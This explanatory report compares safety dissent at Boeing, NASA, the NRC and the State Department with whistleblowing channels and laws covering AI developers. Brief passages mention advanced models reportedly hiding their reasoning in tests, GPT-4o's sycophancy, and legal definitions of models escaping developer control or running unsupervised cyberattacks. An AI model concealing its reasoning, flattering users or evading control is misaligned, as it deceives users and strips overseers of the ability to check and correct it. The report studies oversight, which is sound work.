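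In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. The staff found no sign that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the plane, about the test.

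In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design. When members of Congress raised the email in 2019, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division cited it as a sign that staff felt free to ask questions. They may have, but the email does not show that the engineer got a good answer. If he did not, his question was a lost warning that never got past the people responsible for the design.

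Commercial pressure made it harder to treat MCAS as a serious matter, because it gave Boeing managers a reason to make the software look minor before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In 2013, staff discussed presenting MCAS as an extension of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and training.

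The best-known warning at Boeing came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager on the 737 production line. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes under schedule pressure. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane, and urged the company to stop the line. Boeing did not, and after the first crash Pierson wrote to the chief executive and the board. His account is strong evidence about how Boeing treated bad news, but weaker evidence about what caused the crashes, because the known fault was in the design of the software. Boeing denied any link between his concerns and the accidents.

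The FAA might have caught the problem, but it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Warnings that should have reached the FAA therefore depended on people whose pay and careers Boeing controlled. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The assumption about pilots' reaction times was closer to a shared blind spot, since Boeing and the FAA both relied on it. But it was not a complete one, because the test pilot had taken ten seconds to react, longer than the assumption allowed, years before the first crash.

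Congress responded to the crashes by ordering a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024, about five years after the second crash. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed over 250 people. They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and heard from interviewees who doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its certification staff to make interference harder, but managers could still punish them through pay or the order of layoffs.

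The experts had done most of their work before January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Boeing said staff reports through its Speak Up system in the first two months of that year were up 500% from a year earlier. As with the hospital units Edmondson studied, the increase could mean that staff had become more willing to report or that they had found more to report.

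In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who did certification work to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague thought the plane did not meet the standards. The colleague evidently refused at first, which might be surprising given the results of the 2016 survey. Later that month the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue the final safety certificates for some of its new planes, in alternate weeks. The FAA had regained some confidence in Boeing's work, but its decision is not evidence that Boeing's staff had too.

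### What carries over to AI developers

The burden of proof could easily be reversed in the same way at an AI company. The engineer who doubts the biological weapons test would be in Rocha's position if she had to prove her point before anyone would rerun the test. The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o were in Boisjoly's position, because they had no measurement to back them up. A company can decide before a dispute begins which side wins if the evidence is inconclusive. If it doesn't, a manager with a release date to meet will probably decide during the dispute.

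AI developers can also get used to anomalies. OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026, but that was a single decision, while NASA accepted damage for years. Still, a developer that sees the same odd behaviour in test after test and releases each model without trouble has the same reasons to stop worrying as NASA did.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. After each flight, NASA recovered the boosters and measured O-ring damage to a thousandth of an inch. It also knew roughly how much damage a ring could take and still seal. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much deception an AI model can show in tests before it becomes dangerous. A new model may also behave differently from the last one, so a record of safe releases is even weaker evidence about the next release than the 24 earlier shuttle flights were about Challenger's last. Being observed doesn't change how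 an O-ring behaves, but some advanced models have reportedly hidden their reasoning in tests.

An AI developer can run a disputed test thousands of times before release, often within days, while NASA had only 24 flights to learn from. An engineer's objection would therefore be much easier to check than Boisjoly's was. A manager who refuses to check it has a weaker excuse, at least when a test can answer the question.

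The Challenger launch and the sale of the MAX also required an outside party's agreement. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating it, and Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's approval. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive makes the final decision under the company's safety framework. But the outside parties did not prevent the Challenger or MAX accidents. Thiokol's managers gave way because NASA was a major customer, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it what was wrong. An outside assessor of an AI model would have the same weakness if it learned about disputed tests only from the managers who wanted to release the model.

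## What channels do AI developers offer, and what does the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written procedures for staff who want to take a concern past their manager. The engineer who doubts the biological weapons test could use OpenAI's, even though nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic's published procedure covers only possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it probably wouldn't cover her objection. Laws in California and the European Union protect some staff who report dangers or illegal acts, but they often don't cover disputes over how to test a model.

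Suppose she has already spoken to the colleague who ran the test and to their manager. Both think one attempt per question is enough, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks.

### The objection at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 has one track for misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, and another for safety concerns. It defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in launch processes and in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so a weak test qualifies. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the concern "needs to be further addressed", and does not have to show that anyone did wrong. The ban on retaliation still covers her if the extra attempts make no difference.

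Choosing between the misconduct and safety-concern tracks is harder when someone has broken a safety rule. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. If a test plan required ten attempts and a colleague made only one, an employee choosing a track would have to guess whether he did it on purpose.

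The choice matters because OpenAI promises more to people who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge their reports within two business days and normally gives them an update within 30 days. For some types of case, it may also check about a month after closing the file whether the person has suffered retaliation. The safety track has no deadlines, so with three weeks left before the release, the engineer could get her answer after the model is on sale.

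OpenAI expects staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, but they can go to its Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024. Compliance can use the hotline to exchange messages with someone who stays anonymous, which would help if the reviewers needed to ask the engineer how the test worked.

Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject to check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. This should work well when a warning has been lost. If the manager left the engineer's objection out of his summary, the reviewers should discover that the safety committee lacked information it needed. They can then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

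OpenAI's review would work less well if the committee had read the engineer's objection and dismissed it. The reviewers could then find that the right people had been involved and close the matter without deciding whether one attempt was enough. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation, so the colleague who ran the test does not become a suspect, but it does not promise written findings either. It will tell the engineer when the review has ended, and it warns that some concerns will not be resolved to an employee's "complete satisfaction". Nothing in the policy delays the release during the review.

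The policy also leaves open who the experts will be. Compliance could ask the team that designed the test.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle punishments, such as isolating someone who raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If an employee raises a concern and her manager calls her difficult in her next review, the review could count as either. Ethan Burris's research suggests that penalties for speaking up are likely to take this form.

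The same policy is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, because its examples of misconduct include using non-approved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties. OpenAI therefore had a written rule about channels months before it objected to the researchers' use of Signal. But the policy does not list the approved channels or explain how staff should talk to outside safety assessors, which is where the researchers say the rules were unclear.

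If the engineer gives up on internal channels, OpenAI says she may go to a government agency or Congress without telling the company first. She does not have the same freedom to go to a journalist or an outside expert. In its January announcement, OpenAI said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

### The objection at Anthropic

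Anthropic's procedure is stronger in some ways but covers much less. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, staff can report possible breaches of that policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, the options must include a board member.

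Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. Every quarter it updates the board on the reports, including those it could not substantiate, so a manager who wrongly dismisses a report cannot hide its existence from the board. OpenAI makes no similar promise about safety concerns.

To report the test as a breach, the engineer would have to name a commitment that it broke. She might have managed this under an earlier version of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a general requirement that its tests match the effort it expected from potential attackers, and an attacker would try more than once. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but sets no standard for how hard testers must push a model. The newer wording gives testers more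 freedom to change their methods as the science improves, but it makes a poor test much harder to report as a breach.

She would have a stronger case if Anthropic published the score knowing it was misleading, because the company has promised that its risk reports will be candid. If the people who wrote the report sincerely believed in the test, she would still have only a difference of opinion.

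She could at least ask informally whether something might be a breach, without accusing anyone. Anthropic added this option, along with more reporting channels, when it updated its noncompliance policy internally in February 2026, and it published the new version in March. If the answer was no, she would have to return to ordinary discussion or wait until Anthropic next invited internal criticism of a risk report. It publishes these reports every three to six months.

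Anthropic may have other channels that outsiders cannot see. When the company first published the noncompliance policy, AIWI pointed out that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said that separate, unpublished policies covered other kinds of misconduct.

| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith worry about harm from OpenAI's technology | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
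| What the reviewers decide | Whether someone broke a rule | Whether the right people have enough information | Whether the company broke its policy |
| Time limit | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | None stated | "Promptly" |
| Who tells the board | Staff may notify the audit committee of serious allegations | Reviewers may escalate to the safety committee | Anthropic reports to the board every quarter |
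| Single-attempt test | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement clauses on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any clause it uses must leave people free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This rules out the kind of secret condition that OpenAI put in its exit papers until 2024.

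So an engineer who left Anthropic could say publicly that its biological weapons tests were too weak. But the promise does not release her from her duty of confidentiality, so she might not be free to reveal that the model got one attempt per question, the detail that would let an outside expert judge whether she was right.

### How the other developers compare

Most other developers have published much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the reporting policies of nine companies, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether they can appeal. It drew the criteria from international standards and the particular needs of AI safety, sorted them into five groups, and averaged the group scores to get an overall score.

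| Company | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Quality checks | AI safety terms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
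| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

A score of zero means the institute found no information, so a company with a zero may still have a channel. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the questions about whistleblowing in the institute's survey. Alibaba, also Chinese, has a code of ethics that directs staff to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. Mistral, a French company, states that it has a formal whistleblower policy, and EU law requires any company with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel. Mistral's score of 0.5 probably reflects how little it has published.

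Google DeepMind's high score has the opposite weakness. The company has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, only Google's general code of conduct, and much of its score rests on what Google told the institute, which acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims and has to assume they are true. Google was the only company to score any points for letting people appeal the outcome of an investigation, though it got only 5 out of 10.

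Meta told the institute that it was drafting a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework. Staff could report anonymously, and every report would eventually reach the company's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Those two may well have approved the decision that an employee is challenging. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its score comes from its answers for the previous edition.

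The small differences at the top of the table mean very little. The overall scores for Google, xAI and Mistral do not quite match their scores for individual points. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its Integrity Line offers this, according to its policy. Correcting that would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 5.6. OpenAI also got full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, but its deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. For an engineer with a safety concern, those two scores would be zero, which would lower the corrected average to about 4.8.

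More importantly, these scores measure what companies have written or told the institute. Staff may be too frightened to use even an excellent policy. The institute covers companies' behaviour in a separate indicator. Its standard includes no credible case of retaliation in the past two years and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

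The Future of Life Institute called the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, so even their directors may not know how effective those systems are.

AIWI, which wants companies to publish these policies, helped with the institute's research on them, so the index is not a fully impartial assessment.

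The campaign for publication argues in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* that many dangers of AI are visible only to insiders, who will usually try internal channels first. It cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received a reward from the SEC had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organisation. The figure leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem, but it suggests that many people who go to a regulator have already tried to resolve the problem with their employer.

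Publishing a policy helps even if the policy is poor, because a researcher choosing between two job offers can compare the terms, and outsiders can spot a clause that discourages reports. Anthropic had not published its policy when the campaign began, but it is now public. Companies could also publish annual figures on the reports they receive, as the institute notes Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already do.

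### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main US law written for staff in the engineer's position. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models, and its special protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer, who helps run biological weapons tests, very likely qualifies. A product designer or outside contractor who noticed the same flaw would not.

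According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of SB 53, a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. She can report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over her or the power to investigate.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the types listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

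Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. For a covered employee with a qualifying report, the monthly update partly makes up for the lack of deadlines in OpenAI's safety track. But a company could truthfully report every month that it had decided to take no action, without ever answering the employee's argument.

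The harm that worries the engineer is serious enough for the law to cover, but her evidence may be too weak. She knows only that the test cannot rule out that the model could help someone build a weapon. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that more attempts would push the score over the company's threshold, and a 1% chance that releasing such a model without extra safeguards would lead to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Her estimate of the overall danger is then 0.2%. Most people would find that alarming in a product for sale, but the law sets no numerical threshold, and a company's lawyer could argue that the danger is neither specific nor substantial.

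She could strengthen her case by rerunning the test with a hundred attempts, but her manager has refused to allow it. The NASA engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing were also refused the evidence that could have supported their concerns.

The engineer might do better by reporting a violation. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the company publishes the low score as evidence of safety, she could argue that the statement misleads the public. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence would be weaker if the company had already read a written objection explaining why the score was too low. An engineer who expects a dispute therefore has good reason to put her doubts in writing before the company publishes.

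SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking that framework violates the law. A breach of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily violate the law, because Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document. An employee who reports a real breach of the voluntary policy may therefore have only Anthropic's own promise to protect her.

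Under SB 53, an employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October might benefit from this rule if they sued and a court found that the law protects their warnings. OpenAI would then have to produce strong evidence of the misconduct it has so far described only in general terms.

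California's general whistleblower law still protects staff outside safety roles. It covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a supervisor or a public agency. A product designer, for example, would be protected when reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Illinois has passed SB 315, whose provisions on whistleblower protection and anonymous reporting closely resemble California's.

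### European law

European law would probably give the engineer her best chance of protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive requires a company to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove it acted for another reason.

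The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. If other developers routinely give a model many attempts, a test that allows only one may fall short. The engineer's technical argument, which her manager called a difference of opinion, would then be a report of a possible breach of the law.

She would not have to be certain, because the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. OpenAI accepts in the European appendix to its policy that this includes good-faith reports where it is unclear how the law applies. An argument about whether a testing method is good enough could easily be such a case.

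The directive also covers more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when they have already reported the problem and nobody took proper action in time, or when they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But companies have up to three months to respond to a report, so an engineer with three weeks until a release could not simply wait for the deadline to pass.

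The main limit is geographical. OpenAI applies its European terms in EU member states where it has at least 50 employees. An engineer in San Francisco cannot rely on those terms, even if she tested a model that the company sells in Paris.

European protection also depends on staff knowing about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, lists reminding workers every year of the company's whistleblower policy as one example of a healthy risk culture. Annual reminders would be an easy way to reduce the confusion about reporting systems that AIWI found at the developers.

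### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

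The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, whatever their role. They could report weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, AI-related violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

This would be a large improvement on SB 53 for the product designer or the contractor. It would change less for the engineer, who would still need to point to a specific danger. She could argue that refusing to rerun a doubtful test is a failure to respond properly, but her success would depend on whether a court treated the missing attempts as a danger or as uncertainty about one.

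Another effort in Congress could remove state protections. In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the draft would protect whistleblowers and override state rules on AI development for three years. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the proposal would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

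A national law could be better for staff than a mix of state laws because their rights would no longer depend on where they worked, but it could leave them worse off if Congress removed SB 53's protections without passing equally strong ones. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will push for safety rules for the most advanced models, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

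### What a stock-market listing would add

If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares as planned, US law will give them extra duties towards staff who report fraud. Most come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

Under that act, the audit committee of a listed company's board must give employees a way to submit anonymous concerns about accounting and auditing. That requirement would not help the engineer, whose concern is about neither. But the act also forbids a listed company to retaliate against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is fraud against shareholders or a breach of the SEC's rules. This protection covers reports to a supervisor as well as to the government.

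A listed AI developer must describe its risks to investors, and it may tell them that it tests its models thoroughly. An engineer who knows that managers rejected a stronger test because they feared the result could reasonably suspect them of deceiving shareholders. Her claim would be much weaker if her manager honestly believed that one attempt was enough, since a mistake about test design is not fraud.

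In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court made this protection easier to use by ruling that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The employer can still defend itself by proving that it would have acted the same way without the report. The ruling should help technical staff whose managers penalise them for a report without meaning to retaliate.

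Some of these rules apply before a company lists its shares. The SEC accepts reports about private companies that raise money from investors, and no company may stop people from contacting the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. A listing would mainly give more staff a legal claim against their employer. It could also increase the pressure to stay quiet, because voicing doubts about a flagship model might lower the value of colleagues' shares.

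### Disagreements outside the protected categories

The laws protect people who report a danger or a breach. Many technical disagreements at an AI developer involve neither, or none that anyone can show yet.

SB 53 would probably not have protected the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o, because they had no violation to report and a chatbot's sycophancy falls far short of killing 50 people in one incident. OpenAI's current safety track would cover them if they thought the model might harm users.

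Research decisions are also hard to fit into these laws. Korbak and Balesni worried that new designs would make models' reasoning harder to read. A company that adopts such a design breaks no obvious rule, and the danger may not appear until several models later. An engineer who objected that the company was giving up one of its best ways to detect misbehaviour might still be unable to name a specific and substantial danger today.

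The same is true of objections to how much risk a company accepts. Two engineers can agree that a model has a 0.2% chance of contributing to a disaster but disagree about whether to release it. An investigator can't settle that disagreement by looking for a broken rule, and an employee who thinks a 0.2% risk is too high can report only her judgement.

An engineer who consults an outside expert about a test before accusing anyone also has little legal protection, because the US laws mostly cover disclosures to government bodies or to people inside the company. She would be better protected if she took an unchecked claim directly to the attorney general.

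OpenAI's policy covers more of these disagreements than the laws do, because it accepts any good-faith concern about harm. But most private employment in the United States is at will, so a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. An engineer whose objection falls outside the laws would be relying on the company to keep its promise and to judge whether it had done so.

If legislators protected every technical objection, almost anyone facing dismissal could claim retaliation, because engineers disagree about tests every day. Courts would have to decide whether a company had fired someone for being difficult or for raising a valid objection about a technical matter such as best-of-N sampling, and managers might keep sceptical staff out of the meetings where they could object. A narrower rule could protect an employee who records a technical objection to a safety test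 before release, without obliging the company to agree with her. SB 53 already identifies the employees for whom such a rule would matter most, but it protects them only once they have a danger or a violation to report.

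## How have formal dissent procedures worked in other institutions?

Some public institutions have a procedure for staff who think a decision is wrong even though nobody has broken a rule. Most of these procedures followed a disaster or a failed policy. They have brought objections to senior officials' attention, and some also require the institution to decide who is right, but they have done much less to protect the people who object.

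*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six US agencies by the non-profit Project On Government Oversight, distinguishes procedures for reporting dissent from procedures for resolving it. If the engineer who doubts the biological weapons test worked at one of these agencies and it had only a reporting procedure, a senior official would read her argument but would not have to act on it. A resolution procedure would also require the agency to decide whether one attempt per question was enough.

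### The US nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, has two formal procedures for dissent. Staff can file a non-concurrence while a decision is still in draft, or a Differing Professional Opinion after the agency has made it. The NRC introduced the Differing Professional Opinion in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the non-concurrence process in 2006. It expects staff to try to settle the disagreement informally before using either.

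As POGO describes it, a Differing Professional Opinion goes through these steps:

1. An employee or contractor sends in the objection by email. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous can use a surrogate, who speaks to the reviewers for them.
2. The programme's manager sets up a panel, normally of three people who know the subject and work outside the chain of command involved. One should come from a list the objector provides.
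3. All sides agree on a written summary of the issues.
4. The panel reads documents, interviews staff and sends its report to the objector and to a senior manager, who makes the decision.
5. An NRC employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, whose decision is final.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both procedures. New research had suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than part of its licence allowed for. Peck thought the reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand the shaking. He filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a Differing Professional Opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed, largely because engineers had already analysed the plant for a stronger earthquake on another fault. The NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014 and published the file.

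Peck lost, but people with relevant expertise had examined his objection, and outsiders could read their reasons. The procedure's weakness was that it took about 14 months, during which the reactors kept running.

The Project On Government Oversight reports that it is not uncommon for formal objections at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lead the agency to change or clarify its policy. In 2019, an employee who disagreed with the agency over reactor fuel lost at first and then appealed. The executive director thanked him and said his objection had led to several important changes in the agency's processes.

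A dissent procedure can be too slow to affect the decision in dispute. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with a single generator, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed Differing Professional Opinions against the agency's approval. Most such cases between 2005 and 2013 had taken 200 to 300 days, so at that pace the 62 days would have ended long before the agency answered.

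The record on retaliation is worse. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said it had led to a worse performance rating. Both groups were small, since staff filed only about three Differing Professional Opinions and 15 non-concurrences a year between 2010 and 2018. People who felt badly treated may also have been more likely to respond, and the surveys did not test whether the objection had caused the treatment.

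But a larger survey in 2015 had similar results. Across the NRC, 20% of respondents did not believe they could raise a concern without fear of retaliation. Troy Pruett, a senior manager who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion himself, wrote in 2017 that executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". Staff had another reason for caution because of the actions of the NRC's inspector general, who is supposed to investigate retaliation. In 2012, after an engineer named Lawrence Criscione sent congressional offices an unclassified report about a reactor downstream of a large dam, the inspector general referred him for criminal prosecution, but the prosecutor declined to bring a case.

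In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter time limits for handling formal dissent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences had taken 59 working days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a Differing Professional Opinion fell from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. The NRC plans to save time by freeing reviewers from their other work, refusing to reopen issues it has already settled, and spending less effort on objections with little bearing on safety.

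The new limits would suit the engineer because a non-concurrence filed at once should be finished within the three weeks (15 working days) before her company plans to release its model. But she and her manager disagree about how much the extra attempts matter, so an official who shared his view could rank her objection as minor before anyone had examined it. The NRC has tested the faster process on only two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 working days on average. Congress and the White House had pressed the agency to speed up its work. A 2018 survey found that most objectors cared more about whether the procedures were effective than how fast they were.

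### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In November 1970 more than 50 US diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the State Department fire them. The department did not, and in February 1971 it gave its staff a formal right to dissent. Berndt and Holzer recount these events in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. Berndt is a historian at the department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel.

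The first instructions did not require anyone to act on a dissent. A group of younger officers objected, and in April 1972 the State Department set up the Dissent Channel in its lasting form, with the Secretary's policy planning staff responsible for replying. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), that office has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. It does not have to change the policy or investigate who is right.

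The best-known dissent came from the US consulate in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan. In April 1971 its staff sent a telegram protesting the US government's failure to condemn killings by the Pakistani army, and the consul general, Archer Blood, backed them. The telegram reached Washington and won support in the State Department. But because Nixon was using Pakistan's ruler as a go-between with China, he kept his policy and had Blood recalled. A better channel would not have helped Blood, because Nixon already knew about the objection and cared more about China.

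In early 2017, over 1,000 State Department employees signed a Dissent Channel message against President Trump's first ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. The message leaked, and the White House press secretary said the signatories should "get with the program or they can go". Bethany Milton, the message's main author, told the Project On Government Oversight that she never suffered retaliation but believed that one colleague had. With so many signatures, the message was closer to a petition than to the private advice the channel was meant for.

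David Holmes had more success in 2013 with a dissent about the department's confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to the award he received from the diplomats' association, the dissent led senior officials to reassess their approach. Holmes had proposed a better way to organise the work, which is much easier for a government to accept than an attack on a policy the president has chosen.

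Observers disagree about how often dissents have any effect. Berndt and Holzer think that they often shape policy discussions and that some influence how leaders approach the same problem years later. The Congressional Research Service thought they might rarely affect policy, judging by the few that were public. Neither view rests on good evidence. The department keeps recent dissents secret, and those that leak tend to be the angriest, on the most contested subjects, so they probably had less chance of success than the rest.

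Staff rarely use the channel. They sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017. One reason is fear of retaliation. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for using the channel, but the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. In the 1990s the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates and received a formal reprimand but kept her job. The department also dismisses diplomats who fail to win promotion in time, so a reputation as a troublemaker can end a career even if no one orders retaliation. A more innocent reason is that most disagreement takes place in ordinary meetings and memos.

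The State Department's Dissent Channel still exists. Rules revised in January 2026 exempt its messages from the review that many other staff statements need (State Department, 2026). In 2025, staff used the channel to send a message opposing the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The message prompted inquiries in Congress, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the diplomats' association publishes, but the government dismantled the agency anyway.

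Speaking candidly seems to have become harder since then. In AFSA's survey of August and September 2026, some respondents said that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. *Trust is Gone* (2026), AFSA's report on the survey, also records worries that the department would use AI to capture employees' emails. The 1,061 respondents chose to take part, and AFSA is a union in open conflict with the administration, so the survey is better evidence that such pressure exists than of how widespread it is.

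### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget could also waive its technical requirements. NASA therefore created technical authorities, senior specialists in engineering, safety and crew health whose funding does not depend on a programme. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the agreement of the authority responsible for it.

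NASA also created a procedure for dissenting opinions. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, then each side's position, reasons and recommendation. A manager decides, and a dissenter can appeal level by level up to the head of NASA. According to POGO, this had happened at least twice by 2020. The disputed decision is normally on hold until the dispute is resolved, and a manager can go ahead sooner only by accepting responsibility for the risk.

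This would have changed the position of Rodney Rocha, the engineer who wanted pictures of Columbia's damaged wing. His managers could not have refused the pictures just because nobody had shown a mandatory need for them. He could have made them write down why they thought the pictures unnecessary, then taken their answer to someone more senior. But he would still have had to start the procedure, and he had been unwilling to go over his managers' heads even by email.

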